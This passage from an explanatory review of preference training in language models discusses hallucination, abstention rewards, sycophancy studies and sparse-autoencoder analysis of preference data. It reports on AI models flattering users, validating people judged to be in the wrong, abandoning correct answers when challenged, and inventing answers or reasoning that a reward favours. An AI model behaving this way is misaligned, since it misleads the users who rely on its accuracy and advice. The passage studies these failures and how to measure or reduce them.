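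In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many developers with fewer resources than a leading company also have to shorten their inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable way to study labellers who cannot verify an answer. But the policy lacked the relevant text too, which a developer would normally try to prevent. The original results show that a policy can learn to persuade when it has little chance to learn the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

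### Errors that begin before preference training

Hallucination can occur without biased labellers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and would arise even if that text contained no mistakes.

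Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors drawn at random. One can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. If this classifier gets a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ of the test set wrong, then the share of false statements that the model generates satisfies

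$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If both terms are negligible and the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, at least 20% of the generated statements are false.

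Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model with no further training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them in 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues cite. One plausible reason for the increase is that a model trained to state facts it does not know learns to do the same elsewhere.

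Later training could teach the model to abstain, but common tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Wang and colleagues add that a reward based only on the final answer can encourage a model to guess and then invent the reasoning.

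Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's chance of being right, $p$, exceeds the threshold $t$, so the model should answer only then. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

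### What preference training adds

Preference training influences what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer, though it does not create the gaps in the model's knowledge. A benchmark that gives zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention never penalises guessing. Preference labels can favour guessing or abstaining, depending on how many false answers labellers catch.

Preference training can correct a popular myth that labellers recognise and still reward an invented date that nobody checks. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The *Nature* version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), lists RLHF among the effective remedies, although hallucinations persist in the best models.

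The experiments with labellers and reward models are better evidence about wording than about content. They do not show that preference training generally makes models state more falsehoods, and in Leng and colleagues' experiments, RLHF usually increased accuracy.

### Rewards for factuality and abstention

Preference pairs can also teach a model to abstain. *TIAR* (2026) describes earlier work that used sets of answers to train models to choose "I don't know" where appropriate. Other recent methods change the reward in reinforcement learning and use questions with known answers, so they don't depend on a labeller noticing an error.

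*TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards. A binary reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while a three-level reward gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. With both, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Under the binary reward, an abstention can never score above average, and the abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero. Under the three-level reward, the model kept abstaining on some questions.

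The three-level reward can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) traces this to how training adjusts the scores within each group, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and the other two are abstentions. Each abstention then gets an adjusted score of about 1.7, whether the reward for abstaining was 0 or −0.9. Early in training, when the model is often wrong, this pushes it strongly toward abstaining. Once all its responses to a question are abstentions, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

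The size of the reward for abstaining still matters when groups also contain correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model tended to get wrong. It also lowers the reward when abstentions become too common and raises it when they become too rare.

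*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents, which encouraged it to express uncertainty instead of giving a false answer. Before this training, the model rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of advanced science. It would otherwise have got most of these questions wrong. The model kept its original accuracy when training included a moderate KL penalty, which discourages large changes in its behavior. Under that penalty, the easiest way to earn more reward was to leave correct answers alone and abstain on the rest.

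Rewards for factuality could also make answers shorter or vaguer, because a model that says less has fewer chances to be wrong. The cautious answers that Hosking and colleagues studied had this pattern, although they came from instructions rather than training on such a reward. Counting answers as correct, wrong or abstained would not reveal the change. For example, "The library opened in the twentieth century" may be correct, but if the model knows the exact year, giving it would be much more useful. If the model does not know the year, the vague answer may be the best it can honestly give.

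## Sycophancy and the dispute over its source

Chat assistants often give in to users who are wrong, but researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. The early explanation was that labellers reward agreement, so preference training teaches models to agree. Three groups tested this explanation in 2026. One found that labellers' preference for agreement is weak and often reasonable. Another found that models are already sycophantic before preference training. The third found that preference training can more than double one form of sycophancy, even when the labels favour correcting the user.

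### Evidence that labels reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and they shifted their answers towards a user's tentative guess. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%. The assistants switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse.

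All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues next looked for the cause in the labels. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

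Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $B$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that favored weights $\alpha_i$ near zero unless the data supported larger values. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, although assertiveness ranked higher in some variations of the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. The regression improves on a simple count because it estimates each feature's effect with the others held fixed, but its belief-matching feature does not record whether the user was right.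 An answer that confirms a correct belief counts as a match, and so does one that respects a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

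These tests were deliberately severe, since the agreeing answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no reasons. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects a preference for explanations. However, the crowdworkers did not hold the beliefs in question, which probably made them more willing than real users to accept a correction.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers made a version of Claude 1.3 less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat such authorship mistakes and give biased feedback more often. The reward model's effect therefore depended on the starting model, the prompts and the optimisation method, as one would expect from the theory of amplification.

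Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, so without the request it had been rewarding some sycophancy that it could detect. But the language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to sycophancy as well.

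### The GPT-4o update and the effects on users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

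*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users reacted well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Both the new reward and the A/B tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so the tests were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please users.

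The episode supports the view that users' approval can reward sycophancy, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because it rates a single answer and comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when the rater wrote the prompt.

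Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. The same group's ELEPHANT benchmark compares models' advice with people's. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used it to test three small open models. In answer to about 3,000 requests for advice, the finished models offered emotional validation 61–89% of the time, compared with 19% for human advisers. Some of those users may have deserved validation, but the models also validated the writer 52–82% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, compared with 7% for people.

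### Whether the user deserved agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. They had a language model label each claim a user made (as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, for example) and then rate the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grading model's verdicts matched those of human experts on about 92% of test examples.

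They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The result is the agreement gap, which is positive if labellers tend to pick the more agreeable answer:

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
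|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the gap was larger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, as expected if labellers care whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

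Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. Its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most harm. For instance, a visitor who wants approval for reading a partner's messages may vote for the answer that gives it. The gap also rose from 7.8% at low stakes to 16.3% at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

How each dataset was made may explain some of these differences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who chose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, recruited people in five countries. But the datasets also contain different conversations and answers, so the comparison can't show that the labellers' role caused the differences.

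A small overall gap can still matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 62% that strong optimisation amplified in the earlier worked example. But that example assumed a preference for endorsing false claims, and these percentages include true claims as well. A reward model that could distinguish true claims from false ones might learn to favour agreement only when the user is right. If it couldn't, it would learn to favour agreement in general, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset full of valid claims could teach this.

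The gaps Bhattacharjee and colleagues report also do not account for other differences between the answers, which Sharma and colleagues tried to hold fixed. The more agreeable answer might also be longer or better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so their results show what the data reward but not what a model would learn from them.

### Instructions to AI judges

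Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether harmless-sounding instructions could lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy. From a list of 3,602 values that other researchers had observed in conversations with AI, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each value, without mentioning sycophancy in the request.

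Some of the guides rewarded sycophancy anyway. For example, the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, Claude also wrote a guide that favoured its opposite. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with each of the 40 guides and tested the resulting models on about 3,300 new prompts.

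After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite guides and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, training toward the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite. The average gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, when it was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

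The result is more impressive for its consistency than for its size. It shows that a judge's instructions can create sycophancy without any human labeller preferring it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values that had this effect. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by seven points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Tests without personal context may therefore underestimate how sycophantic an assistant is with stored information about its users.

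### Sycophancy before preference training

To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had published a copy of the model from each stage of training. All three went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training with DPO or a similar method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

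Yang and colleagues used three tests. In SycEval, a user disputes the answer to a mathematical or medical question, and the score is the share of right answers that the model abandons for wrong ones. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with a view that the user has stated, so a model with no tendency either way would score about 50%. ELEPHANT, the advice test described above, measures whether the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. All scores are percentages:

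| Test and model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
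| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points, came when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that people rarely blame for sycophancy.

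The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases. On the opinion test, a score of 50% is neutral, so Tülu 3 was 35 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42 after preference training. By that measure, fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the excess. Averages also hide changes within ELEPHANT. After DPO, OLMo 3 was more likely to validate Reddit users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong (up from 74% to 88%), but less likely to accept those users' framing of the dispute (down from 88% to 71%).

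Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers on the opinion test, and measured how far each training example pointed in that direction. Preference data and fine-tuning data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning as during preference training. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets.

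This analysis is weaker evidence than the behavioural tests. One of the highest-scoring datasets consisted of mathematical word problems, and high-scoring examples often had cheerful wording and named characters, so the direction probably captures more than sycophancy. In OLMo 3, pushing the activations along this direction barely increased sycophancy, although pushing them the other way reduced it. Yang and colleagues also found that chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three preference datasets, which suggests that preference training pushes models towards agreement.

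Other language models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, which complicates the conclusion further. A model fine-tuned on this data can be sycophantic before its own preference training because it imitated models that had learned to please labellers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

### Sycophancy from pairs that do not show it

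Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the same copies of OLMo 3 and found that preference training had a large effect. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model they tested answered correctly. A user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The fine-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After DPO, it switched 32% of the time, and the final stage of training changed that rate little.

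About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from delta learning, a method that needs no judge. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. When Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate rose to 38%. When they swapped the labels on the same pairs, so that the weak model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

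The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions to 39%, from 58% with the original labels, partly because many of its answers ran on too long to contain a readable choice. The 0.6% rate shows how much the labels matter, but the swap isn't a usable remedy for developers.

OLMo 3's preference data contained almost no examples of the sycophancy it produced. Only 4% of the preference pairs involved multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and the chosen answer did not give in to a false correction in any of them.

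They also checked whether the labels favoured agreement more generally, as Shapira and colleagues' explanation would require. Agreement was slightly less common in chosen answers (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. A model that learned only what these labels reward should therefore have become better at correcting users.

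### The log-ratio of the two source models

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, predicting the label means recognising which model wrote which. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the chosen model $C$ would write answer $y$ to the prompt, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the rejected model $R$ would. Given two answers, one from each model in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$:

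$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

The right-hand side has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything the chosen model writes more often than the rejected model.

Blank and colleagues apply this to sycophancy by replacing the probabilities of whole answers with $s_C$ and $s_R$, the rates at which the two source models give in to a challenge. Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, so the log-ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ is 3.1, or −3.1 if the labels are swapped. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of source models, the log-ratio accounted for about 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

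The derivation applies only to the kinds of prompt in the training data, and hardly any of those contain a challenge from a user. It can explain the result only if the model also applies what it learned about Qwen3-32B's habits from ordinary prompts to disputes with a user. Blank and colleagues show that something like this transfer happens, but they don't show which habits are responsible.

The individual results also show that the log-ratio is not the whole explanation. The fine-tuned model started at 12.5%, and the last column gives its rate after DPO:

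| Source of chosen answers (rate) | Source of rejected answers (rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.54 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.23 | 6.6% |
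| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.23 | 24.5% |

The OLMo-2 results support the log-ratio over a simpler explanation based on size. The smaller OLMo-2 model was more sycophantic, and training towards its answers increased sycophancy, while training towards the larger model's answers did not. But the last two rows contradict the log-ratio's prediction. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the trained model's rate of sycophancy. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must have contributed. The strong overall correlation is probably due in large part to the six pairs that included Qwen3-0.6B, since their log-ratios were by far the most extreme.

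The contrast between the two answers also mattered. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, the rate rose only to 21%. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce OLMo 3's sycophancy by removing bad preference pairs. They searched for these pairs with probe-based data attribution, which measures how DPO changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. But removing as many as 60,000 of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, which suggests that a few bad pairs did not cause it.

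Another method instead tried to select the most sycophantic pairs. It compared how probable each answer was with and without an instruction to yield to social pressure. A pair ranked highly if the instruction raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-ranked delta-learning pairs made the model at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. On an older dataset that did not use delta learning, the method did find pairs that increased sycophancy.

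Each delta-learning pair seems to contribute a little to the sycophancy, because each contrasts the same two source models. A model trained on 10,000 random pairs gave in 14% of the time. The rate rose to 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000. That last rate is about the same as for the released model, which was trained on the full mix, so discarding more than 70% of the data at random would leave the sycophancy nearly unchanged.

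Blank and colleagues suggest choosing source models with similar rates of sycophancy, or drawing answers from a large pool of models. Training on the other main part of OLMo 3's data, for which GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 models, raised the rate to only 21%. Tülu 3's original preference data also came from a varied pool, and the model's sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with delta-learning pairs for the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%.

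### One model, two conclusions

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's SycEval score by only 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues found that it raised the model's rate of giving in by 19 points. Both tested the same copies of the model, but in SycEval the user always proposes a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence. In Blank and colleagues' main test, the user only objects, so the model has to abandon a right answer and find a wrong one itself.

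Blank and colleagues also ran six challenges that did name a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and reported them separately. Those results largely reconcile the two papers:

| Model and preference data | Type of challenge | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, original data | Names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3, original data | Names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% |
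| OLMo 3, delta-learning pairs with swapped labels | Names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3, delta-learning pairs | Names no answer | 11.4% | 27.0% |
| Tülu 3, delta-learning pairs | Names a wrong answer | 71.4% | 59.7% |

Before DPO, OLMo 3 already adopted a wrong answer almost every time the user named one, so the rate could hardly rise. Yang and colleagues' main measure divides the fine-tuned model's score by its score after preference training. It would be 40% for challenges that name no answer, 101% for those that name one, and 78% for all 17 challenges together.

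The scores on SycEval's medical questions may show the same ceiling. OLMo 3 abandoned 87% of its correct medical answers before DPO and 82% afterwards. On mathematical questions, the rate rose from 47% to 54%.

But a ceiling cannot explain the results for Tülu 3, which had room to move in both directions. The same training made it more likely to give in to a bare objection and less likely to accept a wrong answer the user proposed. The two behaviours are therefore at least partly separate. A model might accept a proposed answer because fine-tuning taught it to follow whatever the user supplies, and give in to an objection because preference training made it doubt its first answer. Neither group tested these explanations.

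The two papers agree that DPO on Tülu 3's original preference data reduced how often the model gave in. Their findings are compatible if fine-tuning establishes much of a model's sycophancy and preference training raises or lowers particular forms of it, depending on the data. However, Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions with short answers, so their results don't cover flattery or bad advice.

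### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different effect of changing the training data. If labellers' preference for agreement is the main cause, changing the labels on pairs where the user is wrong should change the model's sycophancy, even if a single model wrote all the answers. If the source models are the main cause, the result should depend on who wrote the answers, even if labellers always choose the answer that corrects the user. If fine-tuning is the main cause, neither change should have much effect, and a model fine-tuned on less sycophantic answers should remain less sycophantic after preference training.

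A single experiment could test all three. Researchers would fine-tune one pretrained model on two datasets, one written to contain as little sycophancy as possible, and then give both versions several kinds of preference training with the same prompts. To test the labels, they would have one model write both answers to each prompt and compare ordinary human labels with a version in which the correction always wins when the user is wrong. To test the source models, they would keep that labeling rule and vary which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, including pairs of equal quality but unequal sycophancy.

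The choice of tests would matter as much as the training. The researchers would need challenges that name a wrong answer, challenges that do not, questions of opinion, and requests for advice. They would also have to challenge the model when its first answer was wrong, because a model that has become more willing to reconsider should correct more of its errors, while one that has become more sycophantic may simply follow the user.

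## Finding the features that predict preference in a dataset

In the studies of length, hedging and agreement, researchers picked a feature they suspected mattered, measured it in the chosen and rejected answers, and checked whether it predicted the labels. Sharma and colleagues tested 23 features at once, but they still had to choose the features themselves, and this method can't find a feature that nobody thought to test. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, answers that mention environmental sustainability are rejected unusually often, but a developer worried about verbosity or flattery would have had no reason to check for that.

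In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for such features without a predefined list. They extract recurring differences between paired answers, have a language model name them, and test which ones predict the preference labels. They apply the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena votes and pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

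Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which has a mixed record. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review large tests in which simpler methods did better at detecting a concept the researcher had already named, or at making a model express it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified, which is the task here.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

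A preference dataset has three ingredients: the prompts, the answers and the labels. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the answers and $c$ records which one won, the probability of a given example is

$$P(x)\; P(y_A, y_B \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two answers, so that the labels could reveal whether people like or dislike it. If both answers to every prompt take a secular view, or both take a religious one, the labels cannot show which view people prefer, no matter how many people vote. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the labels.

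Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and answers, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels. The savings could be large. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report paying annotators between $28 and $90 an hour for Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the source of the answers matters. Both projects told annotators to start conversations about values, but the models' answers vary in different ways. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write several answers at once that represent "diverse values". Those answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content,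 such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose that instruction because independent samples were too alike. When they drew four answers to an everyday prompt from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. With the instruction, 60% did. They also had GPT-4o label PRISM's original answers, always choosing whichever was closer to a given set of values, but models trained on these labels barely changed. Models trained on more varied answers to the same prompts beat their starting versions roughly 70–90% of the time.

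### How the sparse autoencoder works

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per answer, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's:

$$d = e(y_A) - e(y_B)$$

Taking the difference $d$ cancels out much of what the answers share, such as their topic, and leaves information about how they differ. But the individual numbers in $d$ have no clear meaning.

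A sparse autoencoder rewrites $d$ as a short list of active features, then tries to rebuild $d$ from that list:

$$z = S\big(W_{\text{enc}}(d - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat d = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, computes a value for each of 32 features, and $S$ sets all but the strongest values to zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, holds one direction in embedding space for each feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's value, and adds up the results. The terms $b$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert d - \hat d \rVert^2$ and doesn't use the preference labels.

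The zeros help make the features readable. If all 32 features could be active for every pair, many sets of features would rebuild the differences equally well, and one feature might combine formatting with refusal. When only about four can be active, the network rebuilds the differences best if each feature matches a single difference that recurs across many pairs. For a pair in which answer A uses a list and answer B refuses the request, the values might be 1.8 for "uses lists", −2.1 for "refuses" and zero for everything else. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

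Each pair has four active features on average. For a batch of 100 pairs, $S$ keeps the 400 strongest values, so a pair whose answers differ in many ways can have more than four. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced this rule to give complex inputs more features than simple ones. Movva and colleagues also trained the network to rebuild $d$ from the first eight features alone, which encourages it to learn a mixture of broad and specific differences.

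Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's internal activations often have tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues used 32 as a compromise, because they found that larger numbers mostly produced duplicates and did not improve predictions of the labels. On Community Alignment, however, an autoencoder with 128 features yielded 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 from the one with 32. A developer looking for uncommon differences might therefore accept some duplicates.

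### Naming the features and testing the names

GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs with values in the feature's top 5% and describing what distinguishes the two answers, for example "does not discuss sustainability or the environment". It does this five times, with different pairs each time.

GPT-5-mini then tests every description on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. For each pair, it marks +1 if the description fits answer A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's real values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity of the five, and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

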